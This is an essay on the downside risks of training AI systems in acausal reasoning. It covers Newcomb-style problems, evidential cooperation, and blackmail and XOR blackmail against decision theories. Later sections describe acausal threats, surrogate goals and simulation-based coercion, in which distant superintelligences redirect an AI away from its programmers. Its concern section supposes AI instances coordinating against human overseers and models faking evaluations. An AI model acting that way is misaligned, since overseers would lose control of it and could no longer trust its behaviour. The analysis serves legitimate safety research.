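# Downside risks of instilling acausal reasoning in AI systems

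## Acausal reasoning and the proposal to give it to AI systems

Acausal reasoning means choosing an action partly because of what it implies about the choices of agents you cannot causally affect. The simplest case is an exact copy of you in a sealed room far away, reading the same instructions and thinking the same thoughts. Nothing you do can affect the copy, but if you pick up a red pen, you have very good evidence that the copy is picking one up too. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether a rational agent should let such evidence guide its choices.

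A small group of researchers now wants to influence how AI systems handle such cases. They hope that systems that take these correlations into account would cooperate better with other agents, including systems that have escaped human control. Such systems respond to choices that they can only infer, which makes the proposal attractive but also creates many of the ways it could backfire.

### Two problems and four theories

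Robert Nozick published the standard test case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box. The predictor has since left, and the contents of the opaque box are already fixed.

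Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If p is her probability that it contains the million, the opaque box alone is worth p × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth that plus $1,000, so she should take both, whatever p is.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. If the agent takes one box, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, it can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box. With these prizes, it would do the same for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

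Defenders of CDT know that one-boxers end up richer, but argue that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever it contained. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she decides, so she can get the million just by predictably taking one box.

The same disagreement turns up in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which is a prisoner's dilemma played against a copy of oneself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note about a language model (RL is reinforcement learning), has a version with small payoffs. These are the points that you get:

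| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You defect | 2 | 0 |

An agent who cooperates gives up one point so that her copy gets two. A CDT agent holds the copy's choice fixed and sees that defecting gets her one point more either way. Her copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0. An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about the copy's. Let s be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as she does. The expected payoff is then s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, for cooperating and 2(1 − s) for defecting. With a perfect copy, s is 1, so cooperating gets her 1 point and defecting gets her 0. Cooperating remains better whenever s is above three quarters. This margin matters for what follows because almost none of the agents the proposal concerns are exact copies.

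Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answers for different reasons. According to FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. The twin computes the same function as the agent, and the predictor has a good model of that function, so the FDT agent cooperates with the twin and takes one box.

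Separating FDT from EDT requires a correlation with no such function behind it. In the imaginary world of the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the usual reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, since a lesion does not model anyone's reasoning. Defenders of EDT point out that the agent may already feel the urge to smoke, in which case she already has the evidence and smoking adds none. But as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, EDT repaired in this way can also end up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and would then lose most of its appeal for anyone who wanted it to produce acausal cooperation.

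Updateless decision theory (UDT), which departs furthest from common sense, holds that one should follow the policy that looked best before one's present observations came in. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, describes this as finding the best mapping from observations to actions across all the ways the world might go. Wei Dai first described the idea in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and worked through a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You have $100, and the coin has landed heads. An agent whose policy is to pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050 if the predictor never errs, while an agent whose policy is to refuse has $100 either way. So the UDT agent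 pays, despite knowing that the coin landed heads and she will not get the $10,000. Ordinary CDT and EDT agents keep the $100 because they start from what they now know.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show how observations affect a choice. Both boxes are transparent, and the million is there if and only if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take one box upon seeing it. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because she already knows what they contain. UDT and FDT agents take only one. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that taking both is plainly the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more, but grants that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box gets a million. The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether an agent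 who can already see the million should care that agents who would take only one box are more likely to find it there. An updateless AI system will therefore sometimes accept a guaranteed loss because of how others treat agents that would accept it.

### Cooperating with agents one will never meet

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) extends the twin's reasoning to strangers. An agent benefits the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere will benefit its own. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) develops the idea from a game that Douglas Hofstadter tried on his friends and colleagues. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each send back a C or a D without talking to one another. Each C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. If all twenty send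 D, each gets $5, and if all twenty send C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D. A lone defector would get $43 and a lone cooperator nothing. But the players also learn from the letter that they think alike about odd problems of this sort. Hofstadter used the term superrationality for cooperating because of that similarity.

Oesterheld claims that we are already in a game like this one with agents across the universe. He calls the claim extraordinary, and it holds only if several things are true.

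The universe has to be large enough to hold a great many agents beyond our reach. Physicists take seriously several ways this could be true: space may be infinite, inflation may keep producing new regions, or quantum mechanics may describe many branches of the world. These are extrapolations, though respectable ones, from measurements of the part we can observe.

Some of those agents must also make decisions in roughly the way we do, so that our deciding to be generous is evidence that they do too. They don't need to have the same options as us, as long as they see themselves as facing the same abstract question of whether to promote the values of others who reason this way.

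An agent must also care about what happens outside its own region. An agent that cares only about its own comfort has nothing to gain from the arrangement, because a benefactor it will never meet cannot make it more comfortable.

Last, both sides must be able to gain from cooperating. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a bit further, for a gain of 1, or build a flourishing society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value these things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering, and faces the reverse choice. If they reason similarly, each has grounds to help the other.

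To illustrate the example with invented numbers, suppose there are a million suffering reducers and a million art lovers, each able to secure 1 unit of value for their own side or 100 for the other. Suppose also that your generosity is evidence that raises the probability of generosity by one percentage point for each of your fellow suffering reducers and by a tenth of a point for each art lover. Your side then loses 1 unit through your own choice and about 10,000 through the choices of your fellows, but gains about 100,000 from the art lovers. Generosity therefore benefits your side until your correlation with the art lovers falls to about a hundredth of your correlation with your own side. Halving both correlations doesn't change this conclusion, because in populations this large it depends almost entirely on their ratio.

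Nobody has a good way to estimate that ratio, and there is some reason to fear that it is unfavourable. The agents who reason most like us probably want much the same things as we do, so they have the least to offer in exchange. Agents with the most to offer, such as a superintelligent AI with alien goals, may be too different from us for our choices to tell us much about theirs.

Oddly, ECL does not require those who receive help to return it. Oesterheld argues that an agent should help fellow cooperators who could never return the favour, because its decisions may correlate with those of others who can help it but whom it cannot help. Benefits can run in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A, without any two of them trading with each other.

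The generous act is harder to identify when the cooperators want many different things. Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions, with weights that give each of them equal gains. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the matter as a bargaining problem among parties who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. He argues against basing the compromise on a convenient way of normalising utilities, and suggests that the parties might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over having no deal. But he finds that this outcome is sometimes unstable, since a subset of the cooperators can do better by leaving and making their own compromise. Anyone who wants to train an AI system to cooperate with distant agents has to decide what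 cooperating means, and theorists have not yet agreed on an answer.

Oesterheld does not think that superrationality changes much in ordinary dealings on Earth. We usually have better evidence about what other people will do than our own choices provide. Copies of a single AI model are an obvious exception, because they all run the same weights.

### The advocates' case

Perhaps the most important of Oesterheld's practical recommendations, in his own view, is to ensure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. Humans are poorly placed to guess what distant agents value. Their smarter descendants should be better at it, but only if they consider the question.

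Lukas Finnveden applies the idea to misaligned AI systems in *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research projects from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Misaligned systems have goals that differ substantially from those their developers intended. Most safety research tries to stop such systems from arising or gaining power. Finnveden asks which misaligned AIs we would prefer if that effort fails. He would like them to lack spiteful preferences, meaning preferences for frustrating what others want, and to value additional resources less as they acquire more. He also lists decision theory, writing that ECL might make it rational for the AIs to act more cooperatively if they use EDT rather than CDT.

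Advocates care how an AI that has taken over the Earth would treat aliens because, they argue, some distant agents partly share our values, though Finnveden allows that the fraction that do may be small. An AI that deals well with those agents leaves them better off by their own standards, and so brings about some of what we would have wanted. ECL adds another reason. Other civilisations may be deciding what sort of AI to leave behind, and if they reason as we do, our leaving behind a considerate one is evidence that they will do the same.

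Finnveden also thinks it reasonably likely that a misaligned AI would give humanity a small utopia as part of a trade with distant civilisations. The solar system is a negligible share of the resources that such an AI could reach, so it would be giving up little. He presents all of this as a backup, significantly worse than building AI systems that are aligned and accept correction.

Other advocates think that acausal cooperativeness is good whether or not humans keep control. If humans keep control, they will rely on AI systems for advice about distant agents, and a bad policy could waste resources that a good one would multiply. It is far from clear how large the benefit would be, with or without human control.

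These advocates also believe the work is urgent, because of how a CDT agent would redesign itself if it could. It would make itself a one-boxer for any predictor who examines it after the redesign, because the redesign would then cause the million to appear. It would see no such reason to respect correlations that existed before the redesign, including its correlations with distant strangers. Greater intelligence would not necessarily change this. So if an early AI system acquires a leaning towards CDT by accident, the leaning might persist in its successors, or spread to people who take its advice on a subject they have never thought about. By the same argument, a mistaken leaning towards EDT or UDT could also persist.

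### What exactly one would instil

Talk of giving AI systems acausal reasoning covers three interventions that people often run together.

The most modest proposal is to teach competence at decision theory. A competent model can work out what EDT or UDT implies in a given case, and recognise when a problem depends on correlation, without endorsing any theory. DTBench, a set of decision-theory questions for language models, separates this skill from opinion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, scores models on the benchmark's 407 capability questions and leaves out the questions about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing, because those have no objectively correct answers. Someone who teaches competence may hope that the model will then arrive at acausal cooperation on its own, but it might equally become a very able defender of CDT.

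A bolder intervention is to incline the model towards one decision theory. Developers who do this take a side in a dispute that philosophers have not settled, and the systems may keep that inclination for a long time. For this reason, some people who favour acausal cooperation would rather just train models to reason competently about decision theory.

One can also try to incline the model towards cooperation with distant agents. The right decision theory does not ensure this by itself. An EDT agent that cares only about its own surroundings gains nothing it values from benefactors in another galaxy. An EDT agent will also not take part in ECL if it thinks that the universe is small, or that distant agents are too unlike it for its choices to be evidence about theirs. Nate Soares, who wrote the FDT paper with Yudkowsky, makes a related complaint in *Decision theory does not imply that we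 get to have nice things* (posted as So8res). He calls it a common confusion to suppose that agents with theories such as FDT and UDT are friendly to one another. One of his examples is the suggestion that a paperclip-maximising AI would leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds, which is similar to Finnveden's small utopia. Finnveden can answer that in his version distant civilisations reward the AI for our survival, but then the hope depends on those civilisations existing and wanting to do so, which no decision theory can guarantee.

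A developer could also, in principle, train a model to treat unfamiliar values with consideration without ever mentioning EDT. And a model that can explain how an EDT agent would respond to a threat need not respond that way itself. So an argument for or against one of these interventions may not apply to the others.

Developers can attempt any of them in several ways. They can add text to the training corpus that demonstrates the decision-theoretic reasoning they want a model to learn. They can write instructions for the people who give feedback on a model's answers, who might otherwise reward answers that match their own views on Newcomb's problem. They can use a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's words, to tell the model to consider what would happen if every instance of it gave the same answer. In reinforcement learning, where a model receives rewards for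 its choices, they can choose the games, the opponents and the scoring rule.

It is unclear whether any of these would hold in the situations that matter. Finnveden, in the Forethought article, worries that fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) may produce a shallow fix that covers only the cases trainers can test. He cares about strange future cases in which humans no longer have full control, and nobody can stage those in advance. As a fallback, he mentions training several models under different conditions and deploying whichever does best on the evaluations. He calls this a hail-mary effort, partly because the models might recognise what the evaluators were looking for and fake it. He still sees reason to try because decision theory may be easier to influence than corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction), so the attempt could succeed even where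 alignment had failed.

The proposal raises four concerns. An AI that responds to agents whose existence it can only infer may also give in to blackmail from them, even if it never receives a threat. Instances of one AI system may use the same reasoning to coordinate against their human overseers. An AI whose choices depend on its beliefs about distant or hypothetical agents may behave in ways that its developers cannot predict. Finally, work on acausal reasoning may divert effort from keeping AI systems safe and under control.

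## Blackmail that depends on predicting the victim

Suppose a blackmailer demands 10 units of money from an agent and threatens to do 100 units of damage if it refuses. The threat is credible and has already arrived, so the agent can lose 10 or 100 units. CDT and EDT agents both pay, because paying both causes and is evidence of the smaller loss.

Making a threat takes effort, and carrying it out usually brings the blackmailer nothing, so he would rather threaten only agents who will pay. If he can predict how each agent would respond, he won't threaten those that would refuse, so an agent that always refuses loses nothing. One that always pays loses 10 to every blackmailer who finds it.

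Some blackmailers make threats regardless of what they predict, perhaps because they are spiteful, bad at predicting, or bound by an earlier promise. Let f be their share of all blackmailers, and suppose they always carry out their threats when refused. Suppose also that each demand is for 10 and each threat would do 100 in damage. An agent that always pays is threatened by every blackmailer and loses 10 each time. An agent that always refuses is threatened only by the share f, so it loses an average of 100f per blackmailer. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if f is below 10%. In general, f must be below the demand divided by the damage, so refusing works worst when a small demand is backed by a large threat.

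Yudkowsky and Soares give an example with a much lower limit. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He cannot stop the program once it is running, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay. An FDT agent refuses, because she reasons that her decision procedure determines both what she does and what he predicted, so if it leads her to refuse, he almost certainly never started the program. If he wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs her $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so she would pay.

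This policy is hardest to defend when the letter does arrive. A committed refuser who receives it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. She refuses anyway, because agents of her kind get fewer such letters. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed the theory, describes another blackmail case, in which FDT recommends letting the secret out. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such conclusions are odd, but reply that FDT agents end up richer. That reply is less reassuring if the agent is an AI system and the damage falls on other people, who would then suffer harm to deter blackmailers they may never meet.

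Almost everyone agrees that you should bind yourself not to pay if you can do so before the situation arises, a point made in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. FDT and UDT agents also act as if they had bound themselves when they have not.

### XOR blackmail

A predictor can also exploit EDT agents without threatening anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced an example of this with an AI that trades on the stock market. Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with termites and call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

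A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. He sends it only if either the house has no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor is never wrong.

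| | Termites (1%) | Sound house (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Policy of refusing | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

The policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, which is $990 more than refusing. It does nothing about termites, since the predictor did not bring them and has not offered to remove them. All the homeowner gets for her money is that letters come only when her house is sound.

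An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. Given the letter, paying would mean that the house is certainly sound and refusing would mean that it certainly has termites, so she chooses to lose $1,000 rather than $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. An FDT agent also refuses. She reasons that her policy affects whether the letter arrives, since the predictor worked out what she would do, but doesn't affect the termites. According to Soares and Levinstein (2017) in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, paying only changes the circumstances in which the letter comes.

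The figures are more alarming in the original stock-market version. The AI gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher writes to ask it for $100 million. An EDT agent pays, and this policy costs it $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing.

Every payer who gets the letter has a sound house and every refuser who gets it has termites. Defenders of EDT can cite this in its favor, but the refusers would have had termites anyway. The usual fix for EDT in the smoking lesion problem doesn't help either, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an EDT agent pays the predictor even with perfect self-knowledge. In 2017, Soares and Levinstein considered the case fatal to EDT. In the abstract of the journal version, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), they say only that EDT faces counterexamples.

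The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose he is right 90% of the time, whether the agent is going to pay or refuse. Once she has the letter, the chance of termites is 8.3% if she refuses and 0.1% if she pays. Her expected loss is about $83,000 if she refuses and $2,100 if she pays, so she still pays. With these stakes, a predictor who does slightly better than a coin toss can get her to pay. AI systems are natural targets because, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

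Someone might also try to plant the correlation. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries (2020)*, an adversary could make an EDT agent do almost anything by convincing it, perhaps by tampering with its training data, that a bad choice is correlated with a good outcome among agents like it. An agent with a good model of itself could see through many such correlations, but not a perfect one like that in XOR blackmail.

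An EDT agent avoids this weakness if it chooses its policy before any letter comes, because it would then compare $10,990 with $10,000 and resolve to refuse. A developer who wants EDT's willingness to cooperate without this weakness would therefore also have to make the system updateless and accept that it will sometimes ignore what it has learned.

### Threats that nobody sends

In an acausal threat, the victim infers the threat by modelling the threatener, without receiving a message. For example, an agent in a distant galaxy might want statues of itself built everywhere. It cannot reach Earth, but it can work out that Earth may produce an AI that hates suffering. It adopts a policy of creating suffering in its own galaxy unless it predicts that the AI will build statues. If the AI thinks hard enough about what distant agents might do, it can infer this policy.

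Unless a CDT agent suspects that it is running inside the threatener's simulation, it ignores the statues, because nothing it does can change what happens in the distant galaxy. A threatener that foresees this has no reason to adopt the policy.

An EDT agent may build the statues if it takes its choice to be correlated with the threatener's prediction, because building them is then evidence that there will be less suffering. Suppose building the statues would reduce the agent's utility by 10 and the suffering would reduce it by 100. The agent builds them if doing so lowers the probability of the suffering by more than 10 percentage points. A threatener that foresees this does have a reason to adopt the policy, so the agent's readiness to respond to correlations creates the threat as well as the harm.

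A drop of ten percentage points is large for an agent that nobody has observed, because the drop can't exceed the probability that such a threatener exists, models Earth well enough and would follow through. But the threatener can threaten worse suffering. If the suffering were 10 million units worse, a drop of more than one in a million would be enough. When probabilities this small matter, the AI should also consider distant agents that would punish it for giving in or reward it for holding out, and it has little basis for thinking that the statue builders outnumber them.

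An agent that cares only about its own region has no reason to take part in ECL, but it also gives distant blackmailers nothing to threaten. If developers get an AI to care about suffering wherever it occurs, they give it a reason to cooperate with distant agents and give those agents something to threaten. An agent that never models distant agents avoids their threats but also misses the trades. Advocates of acausal research seem well aware of the risk. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, the researchers Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen list possible future work on preventing aligned AIs from learning or revealing harmful information about acausal interactions.

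The best-known acausal threat is Roko's basilisk, which a user called Roko described on the forum LessWrong in 2010. He imagined a future superintelligent AI that would punish people who had known it might exist but had not helped build it. People who had never thought of it would be safe, since the threat could not have influenced them. The post became famous because Yudkowsky deleted it.

Critics usually answer that once the AI existed, punishing people would use up resources and could not make it exist any sooner. People also cannot predict such an AI in nearly enough detail for their choices to depend on its policy, and they can just as easily imagine an AI that would punish those who did help. And someone who would refuse to help even if threatened gives the AI no reason to threaten her. Together these objections seem to me enough to dismiss the threat for human beings.

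The reasons to doubt that such blackmail would work are weaker when both parties are AI systems. Each might model the other far better than a person could model either, and an updateless AI might carry out a pointless punishment because a policy of doing so had looked useful beforehand.

### What FDT and UDT leave open

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT agents avoid giving others an incentive to extort them. If this held for acausal threats, developers could instill FDT or UDT rather than EDT and get acausal cooperation without the blackmail. But an agent may not know enough to tell which demands it should refuse.

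An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) has to know whose behaviour depends on its policy. It pays a blackmailer who would go ahead whatever its policy was, if the damage would be worse than paying, so blackmailers have a reason to look as if nothing could deter them. When the blackmailer is in another galaxy, the agent must estimate by reasoning alone whether the blackmailer's behaviour depends on its policy.

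The theory gives limited help with that estimate. An FDT agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output, although a fixed procedure can give only one output for a given input. *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, compares this to asking how the world would look if a different number were the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that there is no full theory of such questions, or of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together. This matters little for an exact copy, but when an alien has only a rough model of its victim, nobody can say how much the alien's choice depends on the victim's.

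Yudkowsky and Soares also limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma. The claim doesn't cover a threatener that punishes agents for using FDT, but a threatener could do the same to users of any other decision theory.

A threat and an offer can have the same payoffs and differ only in the baseline, which is what the other agent would have done had it never thought of the AI. Suppose a distant agent will create 100 units of suffering unless the AI gives it resources worth 10 units. If the baseline is no suffering, this is a threat, and a policy of refusing may prevent it. If the suffering is a by-product of the agent's industry, which it would shut down in exchange for the resources, this is an offer, and an AI that refuses it is 90 units worse off.

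An FDT agent does not need to classify a proposal as a threat or an offer, since it can consider directly what the other agent would do if it expected a refusal. But the answer depends on the other agent's history and motives, which that agent may have arranged to mislead. For example, it could build the industry first and then offer to close it. A developer who trains a system to accept acausal trades and refuse acausal threats is relying on the system to tell the two apart even when the other agent is very far away.

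A threatener may also have bound itself before it considered how the victim would respond. The victim's refusal then has no influence on that threatener, and an FDT agent that recognises this pays if the payment is the smaller loss. A UDT agent might still refuse if, before it learned about this threatener, refusing looked likely to deter enough others. But the threatener can use the same argument to justify carrying out threats against stubborn victims. Neither theory settles whose policy comes first, so both sides have a reason to commit early. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between AI systems, treats a resolution to follow UDT as itself a commitment.

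### The case that CDT agents are exploitable

Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen think CDT is the more dangerous theory. In their Manifund proposal, they claim that it leaves AI systems open to "acausal money pumps", which could make the systems effectively unaligned. A money pump is a series of choices, each acceptable to the agent, that together are certain to leave it poorer. They do not work through an example, but other researchers have described several ways to exploit a CDT agent.

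In one of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher can release a virus that will crash the market, costing him and a trading AI $150 million each, unless the AI pays him $100 million. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. A CDT agent will pay once the virus is out, so he releases it. Here the limit on f is 100/150, so refusing would be the better policy unless more than two thirds of such researchers would release the virus regardless.

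A CDT agent would protect itself against this blackmail if it could change its own code before the researcher saw it. Soares and Fallenstein therefore suppose that the researcher already has a copy of the original code, which he will study to predict what the AI does, and that the AI only afterwards gets the chance to make itself refuse to pay. The CDT agent regards the copy's choice as independent of its own. If the copy would make itself refuse, no virus is coming and the change is unnecessary. If the copy would not, the virus is coming, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. So the agent leaves itself as it is. If it were certain that the copy would also stay unchanged, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

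Soares and Levinstein discuss another case, which they credit to the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death has perfectly predicted whether the man will stay or flee to Aleppo and has already chosen a city based on that prediction. The man survives only if they are in different cities. A stranger offers him a truly random coin for $1. Letting the coin decide would give him an even chance of survival, because Death can't predict how it will land. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, so one of the two cities already seems to offer at least an even chance of survival. He therefore refuses to pay a dollar for the coin, and he dies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one could turn this error into a money pump, though they do not build one. Soares and Levinstein allow that an agent using some other version of CDT might buy the coin.

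These cases show that predictors can exploit CDT agents, but in all of them the predictor meets the victim or sends it a message or a virus. None of them shows how a distant agent could blackmail a CDT agent it cannot reach. The choice between the theories therefore depends partly on which blackmailers AI systems will face. Nearby predictors are easy to imagine, since developers know their systems' inner workings and thieves might copy the code. Distant blackmailers are far more speculative, but the harm they could threaten has no obvious limit.

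Developers could also train a system to refuse blackmail without teaching it any decision theory. This fixed rule would fail against those who cannot be deterred, but it would not require the system to think about distant blackmailers. Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the acausal researchers, wrote on their Manifund page that even successful work in this area might not be helpful on balance.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

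An agent that cannot deter every threat can try to make failed threats less harmful. Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published it in 2017 under the name surrogate goals, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's literature guide, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The agent gives its successor an extra goal with no real importance and makes the successor care about it slightly more than about the original goal. Threateners then have a reason to target the new goal.

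Suppose an AI that hates suffering builds a successor that also has the surrogate goal of avoiding a certain pattern of blue dots. A blackmailer who would have demanded a concession as bad as 10 units of suffering, and threatened to cause 100, can now threaten to print the dots instead. Say the successor gives in to 70% of threats either way, and blackmailers carry out the rest. The surrogate goal then reduces the average loss from 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 to 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the threats that are carried out produce only harmless dots. The blackmailer gains as much as before, and dots are probably easier for him to produce than suffering.

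Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives another example, in which two agents negotiate over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They can keep these demands but agree that, if the talks fail, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices. They don't have to agree on what would be fair, which is useful when they dispute what counts as a threat rather than an offer.

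These arrangements do not stop extortion, since the victim in the example pays just as often as before. They also do not help against XOR blackmail, because the predictor there never controlled the termites and has no threat to redirect.

Getting both sides to agree is also difficult. If conflict becomes less damaging, each side may be tempted to demand more, and the other may then refuse to take part. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk are still working out what an agent must do to reassure its counterpart that it won't demand more. One candidate condition is that the agent makes the same demands it would have made if the counterpart had declined the arrangement. A stricter one is that it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would decline. The parties may also favour different improvements and end up bargaining over which to adopt.

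Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, because an agent with nothing at stake in the threats could make reckless demands. An ordinary safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could prevent it from ever adopting a surrogate goal if a war killed everyone who could approve. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. The exception would need careful drafting, since it would let an AI alter its own values when nobody could check what it had done.

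Distance makes all of this harder. A blackmailer on Earth might inspect an AI and confirm that it really minds the blue dots, but one in another galaxy would have to predict that the AI had adopted that goal out of all the pointless goals it could have chosen. If the blackmailer failed to predict this, it would go on threatening the original goal.

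## Pressure from simulated copies

A superintelligence too far away to affect an AI on Earth can still build copies of that AI and treat them however it likes. If the AI on Earth can't tell whether it is one of the copies, it has a selfish reason to do what the superintelligence wants.

Adam Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagined a human version. Dr. Evil is on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he learns that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him in a replica of his base. They will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original. Surrender then looks wise, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion.

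Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people could use the same trick on a rogue AI by convincing it that it might be in a simulation designed to deter unfriendly behaviour. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he called this a possible last line of defence, because so much could prevent it from working. In Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky considers what happens when somebody else uses the trick on one of our AIs. He credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with noticing the security problem, and Nelson with an earlier, less general version.

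### How the attack works

Suppose the distant agent that wants statues of itself on Earth works out what kind of AI a civilisation like ours would build, and runs a great many copies of it in convincing surroundings. The copies needn't be exact, as long as our AI can't tell itself apart from them by introspection. Our AI reasons that the copies probably exist and that it is probably one of them, so it believes that the agent controls everything it sees. The original AI on Earth acts on this belief just as the copies do, and builds the statues.

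Yudkowsky calls this probable-environment hacking. The attacker would need very few resources to simulate an AI that is not yet superintelligent, and might gain control of everything that an AI from Earth could ever reach.

No signal passes between the attacker and the local AI, so the attack works entirely through the local AI's own model of distant minds. An AI that never thinks about distant superintelligences will attribute its experiences to ordinary causes, however many copies are running. Believing that the copies exist is enough to influence an AI, even if nobody has built any. The attacker would prefer not to run the copies, but an AI that models the attacker well enough would know they weren't running, so the attacker has to run them.

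The attacker also has to be an acausal reasoner. A superintelligence that used CDT would see that its copies have no effect on the original, so it would have no reason to build them. The local AI therefore has to expect distant superintelligences to use something like FDT and to care what happens in our region. According to the Arbital article, the local AI must also reason about the causes of its experiences and have goals that can be redirected by changing its beliefs about those causes.

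### Which goals the attack can redirect

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that tries to do what its programmers mean. It infers who typed the keystrokes it receives and what they wanted. If it comes to believe that a distant superintelligence is producing the keystrokes, it may start to serve the superintelligence instead. This can happen without anyone tampering with its goal, because the AI serves whoever it thinks is typing. Yudkowsky would rather have some check that depends directly on a signal the AI senses, because humans can send that signal whatever the AI believes about its origin.

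An AI that cares only about its own reward is also vulnerable to this pressure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026) that such an AI would have good reason to think simulators control its reward, because only a handful of real situations like its own exist, while people and other AIs could easily simulate those situations many times. The AI may have no idea which simulators to please, but it still has to act, and it may not do what its developers want if the distant incentives seem to outweigh the local ones. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that AIs that seek such things as reward or continued deployment are often easy to satisfy, which makes it easier for outsiders to win them over.

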